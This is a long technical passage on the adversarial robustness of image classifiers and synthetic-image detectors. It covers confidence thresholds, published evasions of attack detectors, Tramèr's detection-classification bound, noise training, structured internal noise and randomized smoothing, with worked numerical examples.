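The linear detector is relatively easy to defend, because changing its answer on the typical image takes about two-thirds of the 8/255 budget and leaves little for raising its confidence in the wrong answer. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reaching a chosen wrong label took an average distance of 0.013, less than half of that budget, and that label's logit rose almost linearly. If the correct label leads by 6 logits on a clean image, loses that lead over this distance, and the trend roughly continues, the rest of the budget gives the wrong label a lead of about 8. With ten labels, that means a confidence above 99%.

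In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured how confident ordinary networks are on attacked images. Their CIFAR-10 network's average confidence rose from 94.9% on clean test images to 100.0% (rounded to the nearest tenth) after 80 steps of projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, the average rose from 75.1% to 99.9%. In both cases, a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images also accepted all the attacked ones. Raising the threshold would have rejected the clean images first.

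Their budget was 0.1, more than three times 8/255, but the result does not require one that large. With a budget of 0.03, Stutz and colleagues got an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to give a wrong answer that passed the threshold on every test image.

### Robust error at a threshold

To compare systems that can reject inputs, Stutz and colleagues define robust error at a threshold τ:

RErr(τ) = Σₙ max{1[f(xₙ + δ) ≠ yₙ] : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, c(xₙ + δ) ≥ τ} / Σₙ max{1[c(xₙ + δ) ≥ τ] : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

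The function f gives the predicted label, c gives the confidence, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The numerator counts the test images for which some perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer that passes the threshold. The denominator counts those for which some perturbation within the budget produces an answer that passes, right or wrong. The perturbation can be zero, so mistakes on clean images also count if they pass the threshold.

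Suppose an attacker can get 90 of 100 test images past the threshold in some form, and 45 of those with the wrong label. The robust error is then 45/90, or 50%. If the threshold τ is zero, every image passes and the formula gives the ordinary error rate under attack.

For the linear detector, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can push any image past the thresholds in the table, in one direction or the other. The denominator therefore includes every image, and the last column of the table is also the robust error. (Real photographs give the same percentages as synthetic ones because the two groups are symmetrical.)

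Stutz and colleagues choose the confidence threshold τ from clean images alone, so that the system accepts 99% of those it classifies correctly. Fixing the acceptance rate prevents a developer from lowering the robust error by rejecting more clean images.

A weak search for adversarial inputs underestimates the robust error. Confidence is hard to maximise on a network trained to give low confidence on perturbed images, because most small steps barely change it. Stutz and colleagues keep a step only if it raises the confidence in a wrong answer, and otherwise make the next step smaller. They also start some searches from the clean image and others from random points. They tested one such network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with 84 runs of seven attacks. The most successful single run gave a robust error of 23.6%, but taking the most confident error for each image across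 all the runs gave 39.1%.

### High confidence far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that networks built from ReLU units have no general tendency to be unsure about inputs unlike anything in their training data. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input on unchanged, so the whole network is piecewise linear.

The proof multiplies all of an input's values by a growing number α, which moves the input along a straight line through the network's linear regions. Each region is convex, so a line that leaves one cannot return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. There, every label's logit is a linear function of α, so the logit with the largest slope exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, and the confidence in its label approaches 100%.

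Suppose that in the last region the logit is 0.3α + 2 for "cat" and 0.5α − 1 for "dog". The two logits are equal at α = 15. At α = 50 they are 17 and 24, so the network is 99.9% confident that the input is a dog. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two labels have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very mild condition for a normally trained network.

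Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so the proof does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit helps by scaling up images of random noise until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident in some label. The median scaling factor was 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid range, and the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of its images.

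This result matters most when an attacker can submit any image, because high confidence is then no evidence that the input resembles the training data. Hein and colleagues point out that recalibrating the scores or adding a rejection threshold cannot remove the problem, because both work only on the network's output. The result does not explain evasion within a small budget, where the attacked image stays close to a real one.

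A radial basis function network, by contrast, scores an input by its distance from stored training examples. Hein and colleagues prove that it assigns almost equal confidence to every label when the input is far from those examples.

Hein and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by adding images of pure noise to the training set and teaching the network to be unsure about them. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10.0%, which is an even split between ten labels. But when they perturbed the noise to raise the confidence, it rose to 98.5%.

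Training on noise perturbed in this way worked better, keeping confidence on perturbed noise at 11.2%. The error rate on clean images was no worse, at 8.4% compared with 8.9% for the ordinary network. Average confidence on attacked photographs also fell, to 63.3%, even though the network had never trained on any. However, a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images still accepted 59% of the attacked ones.

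### Ten attack detectors

Since attackers can manipulate confidence, a defender might add a separate attack detector that looks for other signs of tampering. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers. They considered an attacker who does not know the attack detector exists, one who has full access to it, and one who knows how it works but has to train a copy on other data.

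The table gives their main results. Lengths are average L2 lengths, and false alarms are clean images that the method flags. An attack on an unprotected MNIST network had a length of 2.05. Principal component analysis, or PCA, describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training images.

| Method | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full access |
|---|---|---|
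| Extra "attacked" label in the classifier | caught 98.5% on MNIST | always succeeded, length 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | caught 98% on MNIST | always succeeded, length 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines internal layers | caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | succeeded with a 34% longer perturbation |
| PCA of the image | worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | evaded by leaving the later patterns unchanged |
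| Classifier that uses only the main PCA patterns | not reported | less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of internal layers | first stage caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | not needed |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | found no difference | not needed |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | succeeded on MNIST, length 3.81 |
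| Disagreement between randomised runs | caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | succeeded 98% of the time, length 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blurring before classification | undid 80% of low-confidence attacks | succeeded with no longer a perturbation |

To evade a detector that is a separate network, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single function. This function has the classifier's usual labels and one more, "attacked", whose logit is (d + 1) times the highest ordinary logit, where d is the detector's logit. If the highest ordinary logit is 8 and d is 0.5, "attacked" has a logit of 12, so the function outputs "attacked". If d is −0.25, "attacked" has a logit of 6, so the function outputs the ordinary label instead. The attacker can then run an ordinary attack on the combined function and treat "attacked" as one more label to avoid.

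Full-access attacks on the network that examines internal layers used perturbations with an average length of 0.227 on CIFAR-10, up from 0.169 for attacks on the unprotected classifier. The longer perturbation would change each value by about one brightness level if it were spread evenly over the image.

Some methods relied on a peculiarity of the data. The PCA method worked on MNIST because the pixels around the edge of a digit image are nearly always black, and attacks usually brighten them slightly. An attacker can evade it by leaving those pixels unchanged, and it fails on CIFAR-10 because those images have no such border. The method that measures similarity in the last hidden layer failed on CIFAR-10 because, in 80% of cases, the attacked image looked more typical of its new label than the original had looked of its true one.

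The randomised method was the hardest to defeat. It runs the classifier 30 times, switching off a different random set of units each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack used a combined function, as before, but the method still caught 60% of the attacked images. The measure of disagreement depends on scores rather than logits, so its gradient varied too much for the search to work well. Carlini and Wagner then fixed many random versions of the network and searched for one perturbation that fooled every version, which succeeded 98% of the time. A developer who tried only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the defence.

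On CIFAR-10, that perturbation had to be about five times as long as on an unprotected network, but it was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten methods they had not completely broken. It made an attack with full access about as difficult as a transfer attack, because both require a perturbation that works on networks whose exact form the attacker has not seen.

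Attackers without the defended model's parameters did nearly as well. Against the classifier with an extra label, perturbations computed on a copy trained on other data succeeded 98% of the time and averaged 5.3 in length, compared with 5.1 for an undefended model. Against the network that examines internal layers, they succeeded 84% of the time on MNIST. Raising κ increased this to 98% but made the perturbations 28% longer.

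### From a robust attack detector to a robust classifier

A rejection threshold and an attack detector both let a classifier decline to answer. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a result about how much this option can help, whatever rule decides when to decline.

He considers such a system robust at distance ε for a given image if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within ε of it. From any such system, he constructs an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2 without the option to reject. Given a possibly perturbed image x̂, the new classifier works as follows:

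1. Run the original system on x̂, and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose the original system is robust at 8/255 and an attacker changes each value in a clean image x by up to 4 brightness levels to get x̂. If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within 8 levels of x. If the system rejects x̂, the new classifier searches all images within 4 levels of x̂ for one the system accepts. It must find at least one, since x itself is in that range and the system accepts it. Any accepted image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from x, so the system must label that image correctly too. The new classifier therefore labels x̂ correctly in both cases.

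The argument resembles a standard result that an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect. The linear detector shows the same factor of two. Without rejection, a change of 0.020 per pixel is enough to alter its answer on the typical synthetic image. The highest rejection threshold that still accepts the clean image is 0.88, the detector's confidence on that image. At that threshold the attacker needs a change of 0.040, exactly twice as much, so the 0.037 needed at a threshold of 0.85 is already close to the limit.

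Tramèr also proves the reverse. One can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a system that is robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of another image that gets a different label. However, the system's accuracy on clean images may be no higher than the original classifier's accuracy under attack.

The constructed classifier is computationally intractable on a large network because it has to search every image within ε/2. But researchers know of no way to make classifiers more robust even with unlimited computing time at inference, and Tramèr argues that the limit is training data rather than computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images, but not on new ones. A claim of robust detection at ε therefore deserves about as much scepticism as a claim of equally accurate robust classification at ε/2.

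Tramèr applied this check to 14 published defences. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier more robust than the best available at the time. Miller and colleagues, for example, claimed 75% accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 under L2 perturbations of up to 2.9. That implies that an ordinary classifier could reach 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best existing one achieved 30%. Raghuram and colleagues reported results on MNIST for perturbations of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed perturbations that large can often replace the digit with another.

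Most of the 14 defences had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed for them. Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences. Tramèr's comparison does not prove any particular claim false, since one of the defences could have been an unnoticed breakthrough.

The theorem still allows rejection to double the perturbation an attacker needs, which is a real gain. Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, perform close to what the theorem predicts. Tramèr cites a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a system with a rejection option that guarantees 37% at up to 8/255. The theorem also does not rule out a fast, robust attack detector for a problem where every robust classifier is too slow to use.

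It also doesn't apply to every kind of attack, because the proof needs a measure of distance in which two changes of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for a printed patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, lacks this property because two small patches in opposite corners of an image don't combine into one patch of twice the size.

The theorem also concerns systems that evaluate each image separately. Some attack detectors instead monitor a user's sequence of queries for signs that someone is computing a perturbation. Several were claimed to be 100% robust against query-based attacks, but Ali, Azad and colleagues found weaknesses in them, some shared and some specific to one system. These defences are not designed to stop an attacker who computes the perturbation on a surrogate without querying the target.

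## Training with random noise

Tramèr's theorem limits how much a rejection option can add, so a larger gain in robustness requires changing the model itself. The method that takes the fewest resources is noise training, in which a developer adds random noise to training images and keeps their labels. The model then learns to produce the same output when the pixel values vary. This works very well against random corruption but helps much less against computed perturbations.

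### The procedure

1. Choose the noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels. A person should still be able to recognise the noisy images, because they keep their original labels.
2. Choose what share of the training images will receive noise.
3. Draw new noise every time an image comes up in training.
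4. Measure accuracy on held-out images, both clean and noisy, and repeat with other values of σ.

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) gives an intuitive reason for the third step. Noise that changes on every pass smears out each training example, so the network cannot fit the example's exact pixel values. If the noise stayed the same, the network could memorise the noisy copy.

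In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) also varied the strength of the noise. For each image, they drew σ at random between zero and an upper limit, so the network saw some nearly clean images too.

Developers can easily get the noise's units wrong. Many training programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the developer adds noise with a σ of 0.1 after the division, the noise has a σ of only 0.025 on the original scale.

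### Setting the noise level

If σ is too low, the noise-trained network does no better on noisy images than an ordinary one. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at several noise levels and tested each at the level it was trained on. With a σ of 0.00625, less than two brightness levels, accuracy was 96.0%. An ordinary network reached 95% on clean images, so noise this faint hardly made the images harder to classify and gave the network little to learn.

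If σ is too high, accuracy on new images falls even though the network still fits its training images. Accuracy on noisy test images was 90.4% at a σ of 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25, while training accuracy stayed above 99%.

The right level depends on the images. The next table gives the same researchers' results for ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger.

| σ in training | Accuracy on clean test images | Accuracy on test images with the same noise |
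|---|---|---|
| none | 75.9% | – |
| 0.1 | 75.5% | 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 74.2% | 65.2% |
| 0.8 | 72.4% | 54.0% |

Training with noise of σ = 0.4 lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points. Larger images probably tolerate more noise because the network can average it over more pixels.

Training with noise can make a network worse on other kinds of degraded images even when its accuracy on clean and noisy images looks acceptable. On CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions such as blur, snow and compression, the ordinary network averaged 76.3% accuracy. Training with a σ of 0.1 raised this to 81.2%, but a σ of 0.4 lowered it to 74.7%. Even the weaker noise sharply reduced accuracy on low-contrast images, from 85.7% to 19.4% at the most severe contrast reduction and from 76.6% to 38.0% in the heaviest fog. An operator of outdoor cameras should therefore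 include fog and poor light in the held-out images.

Compression can also undo the benefit of training on noise. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noise, and it classified 57% of very noisy images correctly when they added the noise directly. On a published JPEG version of the same test, it classified only 10% correctly. If a detector will receive compressed images, the developer should compress the noisy test images too.

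### How much noisy data is enough

The share of training images with added noise can be small. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They added noise at levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 to nine different shares of the images, from none to all. They ran each experiment ten times and tested the networks on clean images and on images with the noise used in training.

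Adding noise to 5% of the training images substantially raised accuracy on noisy test images, and raising the share above about 10% helped little more. Accuracy on clean images was fairly stable with a noise σ of 0.1, but with a σ of 0.3 or 0.5 it fell as the share of noisy training images grew. The researchers found the best balance with a σ of 0.1 or 0.3.

Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, produced a similar pattern. When it affected 20% of the pixels, a network trained only on clean images was right about 25% of the time. Networks trained with noise in 10% to 20% of their images were right about 91% of the time and lost little accuracy on clean images.

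These results apply when the operator knows what kind of noise to expect, such as the grain of a particular camera sensor. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues did not test perturbations computed to fool a detector, so a 5% share may not be enough to make an attack harder.

### The penalty hidden in the noise

For a linear model, a short calculation gives the exact effect of noise training. Let the model's output be z = w·x + b, let t be the target and let the loss be (z − t)². Adding noise ξ to the image changes the output by w·ξ, and the loss becomes

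(z − t + w·ξ)² = (z − t)² + 2(z − t)(w·ξ) + (w·ξ)²

The noise has an average of zero, so the middle term averages to zero. In the last term, the noise in different pixels is independent, so products of two different pixels average to zero as well. Each pixel i contributes wᵢ²σ², and the average loss is

(z − t)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = (z − t)² + σ²‖w‖²

Noise training therefore adds σ² times the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. Ridge regression adds the same penalty explicitly.

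A hypothetical detector with two cues shows how the penalty can help. The strong cue is +1 in synthetic images and −1 in real ones, except in 10% of images, where the sign is reversed. The faint cue is always +0.05 in synthetic images and −0.05 in real ones. The target outputs are +1 for synthetic images and −1 for real ones.

Without noise, the best linear model has a weight of zero on the strong cue and 20 on the faint one. It classifies every clean image correctly, but an attacker only has to shift the faint cue by slightly more than 0.05 to change the answer. With noise of 0.25 in each cue, the best weights are about 0.74 for the strong cue and 0.31 for the faint one. Reversing the faint cue then changes the output by only 0.03, so the attacker has to alter the strong cue by about 1. But accuracy on clean images falls from 100% to 90%, because the model's answer follows the strong cue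 even when that cue is wrong.

Bishop extended the calculation to neural networks. He approximated the network's output y near each image by its gradient and its curvature, which is accurate if the noise is small. The average squared loss is then approximately

(y − t)² + σ²[‖∇y‖² + (y − t)∇²y]

where ∇y is the gradient of the output with respect to the image and ∇²y is the sum of its second derivatives. (Bishop's formula has an extra factor of ½ in the last term, which does not affect his conclusion.) The last term can be negative, so it does not act as a penalty. But a flexible network with plenty of data learns to output the average target for each kind of image. Its errors above and below the target then cancel, and the last term disappears. That leaves a penalty of σ² times the squared length of the gradient, which takes the place of the weight vector in the linear model.

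Bishop also derived the penalty for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. For a detector with a single score p and logit z, it works out as

½σ² · p(1 − p) · ‖∇z‖²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only 0.02 at a score of 0.98. Small noise therefore affects training mostly through images near the boundary, and very little through those the detector already classifies with confidence.

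Bishop was interested in how well networks generalise to new data, rather than in attacks. In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), he compared noise training with three other ways of controlling a network's complexity and recommended adding the penalty directly for most practical applications. His approximation also becomes unreliable at noise levels common today, such as a σ of 0.5, which is half the full range of brightness.

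### Random noise on the linear detector

In the two-cue example, noise training worked because the noise in the faint cue was larger than the cue. Noise hides a faint pattern much less easily when the pattern covers a whole image. If the pattern shifts each of 10,000 pixels by 0.05, a model can average the pixels, which shrinks noise of 0.25 per pixel to 0.0025. The pattern still averages 0.05, 20 times as large as the remaining noise, so noise training does little to stop the model from using it. An attacker can still cancel the pattern by changing each pixel by 0.05.

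The linear detector from the earlier sections has this weakness. Its weight vector has a length of 1, so noise with a σ of 0.25 typically moves the logit by only 0.25. The typical synthetic image has a logit of 2, eight standard deviations from the boundary, so the noise would change the answer for fewer than one in a million billion noisy copies. (This ignores the clipping of pixels that become too dark or too bright.)

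By contrast, an attack that changes each pixel by 0.02 in a chosen direction lowers the logit by 2, because its effect depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The noise changes each pixel by more than ten times as much but moves the logit only an eighth as far.

The logits of the synthetic images have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Across all these images, the noise raises the share that the detector misses from 2.3% to 2.6%, while the chosen change raises it to 50%. A developer who tested only with noise would conclude that the detector was already robust.

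Two more invented detectors, with fewer but larger weights, show how the two measures can differ.

| Non-zero weights | L2 length | Sum of absolute weights | Typical shift from noise, σ = 0.25 | Shift from a chosen change of 0.02 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of size 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 100 of size 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 1 of size 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Noise training with squared loss gives all three detectors the same penalty, 0.0625, but an attacker with a given L∞ budget can move the first detector's logit 100 times as far as the third's.

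The penalty also favours changes that do nothing against this attacker. Suppose 100 pixels always have the same value. A weight of 1 on one of them gives the same logit on clean images as a weight of 0.01 on each. Spreading the weight reduces the L2 length from 1 to 0.1, so noise training favours it, but the sum of the absolute weights is still 1. Spreading does help against an attacker with an L2 budget, because the L2 length determines how far that attacker can move the logit. To protect a linear model against an L∞ attacker, training must account for the sum of the absolute weights, as adversarial training does.

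### From noise errors to the distance of the boundary

Random noise and computed perturbations are still related, because both test how close an image is to the decision boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that a classifier's robustness to one can differ clearly from its robustness to the other. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) then worked out how the two kinds of robustness are related for nonlinear classifiers.

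They proved that, to succeed, a perturbation in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the smallest successful one, where d is the number of pixel values. The result holds for linear classifiers and for others whose boundaries are flat enough. For the linear detector, √d is 100, the same factor as before, and for ImageNet photographs it is about 400.

Their theory also covers perturbations that are partly random. Suppose an attacker is limited to m randomly chosen patterns but can combine them in the best way. The perturbation then has to be about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest successful one. If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10, so an attacker needs far less than full control of the pixels.

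Fawzi and colleagues checked this on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. As they reduced m from d to 1% of d, the average length of the perturbation stayed within 10% of the prediction. They also built a perturbation entirely from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in various sizes and positions, which changed a network's answer without visibly changing the image. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, extended the theory to other kinds of noise, including noise that affects only a few pixels.

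Ford and colleagues turned the relationship into a way to estimate the distance to the boundary from an error rate. If a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies produce errors and the boundary is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here d is a distance, not the number of pixel values, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so with a σ of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of 5.54 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than 20 times that distance.

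The formula explains why even a large improvement in accuracy on noisy inputs makes an attack only slightly harder. At a σ of 0.25, an error rate of 10% corresponds to a distance of 0.32, 1% to 0.58, and 0.1% to 0.77. A distance of 2 would require an error rate of about 6 in 10 million billion, which is too low to check by sampling. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, uses a similar relationship to guarantee a smaller distance.

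To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues found, for each image, the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the median distances to these errors for groups of 50 images were mostly close to the formula's prediction, both for ordinary networks and for those trained on noise.

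Ford and colleagues argue that a nearly flat boundary at the measured distance would produce these error rates. On their account, adversarial examples need not lie in the low-probability pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had described, which random sampling rarely hits. Ford and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices through the space of images. In some slices, an error found with random noise lay in the same region as one they had computed, behind an almost straight boundary. Other slices were more complicated.

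### Where the two kinds of robustness part

The formula can fail for individual images. With a σ of 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.25. A search for an image with that label found one at 0.19, but a search that allowed any wrong label found one labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

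A firmer limit can be proved for noisy images. If a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies are errors, with μ less than half, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. This limit does not apply to the clean image, which could be much closer to an error or much further away.

In Ford and colleagues' experiments, noise training and adversarial training both increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance from an input to the nearest error. Noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance, and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance.

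On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted small L∞ perturbations but handled noise worse than an ordinary network. It classified 78.2% of images correctly with noise of 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. When 20% of the pixels were set to black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but does not help with large ones.

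### Results under attack

Training with noise clearly helps against weak attacks, but the gain shrinks when the attack takes the noise into account. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, trained a small standard network on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise and kept adding noise when they ran the trained network. They tested it against three L∞ attacks with a budget of about 8/255, the last of which averages over many random draws of the noise.

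| Test | Ordinary network | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 74.5% | 68.5% |
| One-step gradient-sign attack | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Stronger L∞ attack that ignores the noise | 0.2% | 25.5% |
| Attack that averages over the noise | 0.2% | 12.0% |

The stronger attack did more damage than the one-step attack on the ordinary network, as expected, but less on the noisy network, probably because the random noise kept disturbing its search. Averaging over the noise removed more than half of the noisy network's apparent gain in robustness.

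The remaining 12% is a real but small improvement on 0.2%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy after 20 steps of projected gradient descent at a similar budget, although the network was different and more accurate. Stalder and colleagues raised their own figure to 18.9% by passing the noisy image through a filter that smooths it but preserves its edges.

High accuracy against a one-step attack can therefore be misleading. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) added noisy images to adversarial training and reported 67.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the one-step attack. They also made several changes to the training at once, so the noise may account for little of that accuracy.

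### Noise inside the network

Ordinary noise is inefficient because it spreads evenly over every direction, so only a tiny part of it lies in the direction an attack would use. On the linear detector, noise of 0.25 per pixel has a total variance of 625, but only one ten-thousandth of that variance lies along the weight vector. If 1% did, the noise would typically move the logit by 2.5, enough to change many answers.

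Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, concentrated the noise in this way. They worked with a small convolutional network that classifies Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and added the noise to the outputs of one of its layers:

1. Train the network normally.
2. Run clean images and attacked versions of them through it, and record how the outputs of the chosen layer differ.
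3. Compute the covariance of these differences, which describes how much each output varies and which outputs vary together.
4. Add random noise with the same covariance to that layer.
5. Freeze the network up to and including that layer, and retrain the rest on clean images with the noise switched on.

They compared this structured noise with two simpler kinds, one with a separate strength for each output and one with equal strength everywhere. All three had the same average variance. The table gives accuracies averaged over ten runs. The attacks had an L∞ budget of 0.16, about 41 brightness levels. AutoPGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and Square is a query-based black-box attack.

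| Change to the test images | Structured noise | Separate strengths | Equal strength | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| One-step gradient-sign attack | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Black square over part of the image | 78% | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Structure mattered most against AutoPGD, where equal noise hardly helped. Equal noise achieved more than half of the gain against the weaker one-step attack. Stronger noise improved resistance to the white-box attacks but reduced accuracy on clean images.

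For each row, Preble and colleagues derived the structured noise from the same kind and strength of change that they then tested, which an operator usually cannot know in advance. This match mattered a great deal for ordinary changes. Noise derived from rotated images, for example, did little for blurred ones. The match mattered much less for attacks. Noise derived from one white-box attack worked almost equally well against the others, and even noise derived from images with plain Gaussian noise came close. Under AutoPGD with a budget of 0.04, the Gaussian-derived noise gave 69% accuracy, compared with 72% for noise derived from AutoPGD itself. At a budget of 0.18, it gave 33%, compared with 25%. A developer may therefore be able to use the method without computing any attacks.

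At low to moderate attack strengths, ordinary input noise with a σ of 0.45 protected the network about as well as structured noise, which was better only against stronger attacks. Combining structured noise with input noise at a σ of 0.25 worked better than either alone, especially against strong attacks. The researchers also tested structured noise on a vision transformer, a different type of network, with CIFAR-10 images. At the best noise strength, it again improved accuracy under attack more than unstructured noise did.

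None of the attacks that Preble and colleagues list averages over the noise, so their figures may be too high, as were those from Stalder and colleagues' less demanding tests. Even on these figures, adversarial training did better than structured noise. With a budget of 0.1, an adversarially trained network classified 74% of images correctly under projected gradient descent, compared with 57% for structured noise.

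## Adding noise when the detector runs

Noise can also protect a detector while it is in use. In randomized smoothing, the system classifies many noisy copies of each image and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that no attack can change this answer with a perturbation shorter than a certain L2 length. Earlier papers had proposed the technique with weaker guarantees.

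### Voting on noisy copies

The method works with any existing classifier, called the base model. To classify an image and find its guaranteed radius, the system does the following:

1. It makes a few noisy copies (100 in the paper's experiments), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and notes which label the base model gives most often.
2. It makes many new copies (100,000 in the experiments) and counts how many get that label.
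3. From the count, it computes a lower bound p on the true probability that a noisy copy gets the label. The bound holds with a chosen confidence, here 99.9%.
4. If p is one half or less, it abstains. Otherwise it returns the label and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The second step needs new copies because the label that happened to win the first vote may have been lucky in that sample.

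Suppose σ is 0.25 and the base model labels 90,300 of the 100,000 copies "synthetic". The lower bound is about 0.90 and the radius is 0.32. A lower bound of 0.99 would give a radius of 0.58. If the system used only 1,000 copies and the model labelled the same share "synthetic", the bound would fall to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.28.

A system that needs only the label can use far fewer copies. It abstains if the vote is too close for a statistical test to establish the winner. With 100 copies and a 0.1% limit on wrong answers, it needs a vote of at least 67 to 33 to return a label.

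### Why a short perturbation cannot change the vote

Suppose the base model labels 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly, again with σ = 0.25. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the image shifts every noisy copy by δ. This helps the attacker if the base model mislabels more of the shifted copies. Nobody knows where the mislabeled points are, so the proof assumes the arrangement that is worst for the defender.

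The errors make up only 1% of the original cloud, so they take up the largest share of the shifted cloud when they lie where it is densest relative to the original. This relative density increases in the direction of δ, so in the worst case all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.58, for 1% of the original cloud to lie beyond it.

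After a shift of length r towards the boundary, the share of copies still on the correct side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

After a shift of 0.3, 87% of the noisy copies are still on the original side of the boundary. The share falls to one half only when the shift reaches r = 0.58, which puts the image itself on the boundary. No other arrangement of the errors would let a smaller shift change the vote.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to a network's nearest error. Their estimate applied to a single prediction and assumed an almost flat boundary, whereas this guarantee applies to the majority vote and holds for a boundary of any shape. The base model may still misclassify an input very close to the image, but isolated errors do not change the majority.

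With more than two labels, the full theorem uses a lower bound p_A for the winning label and an upper bound p_B for the runner-up:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

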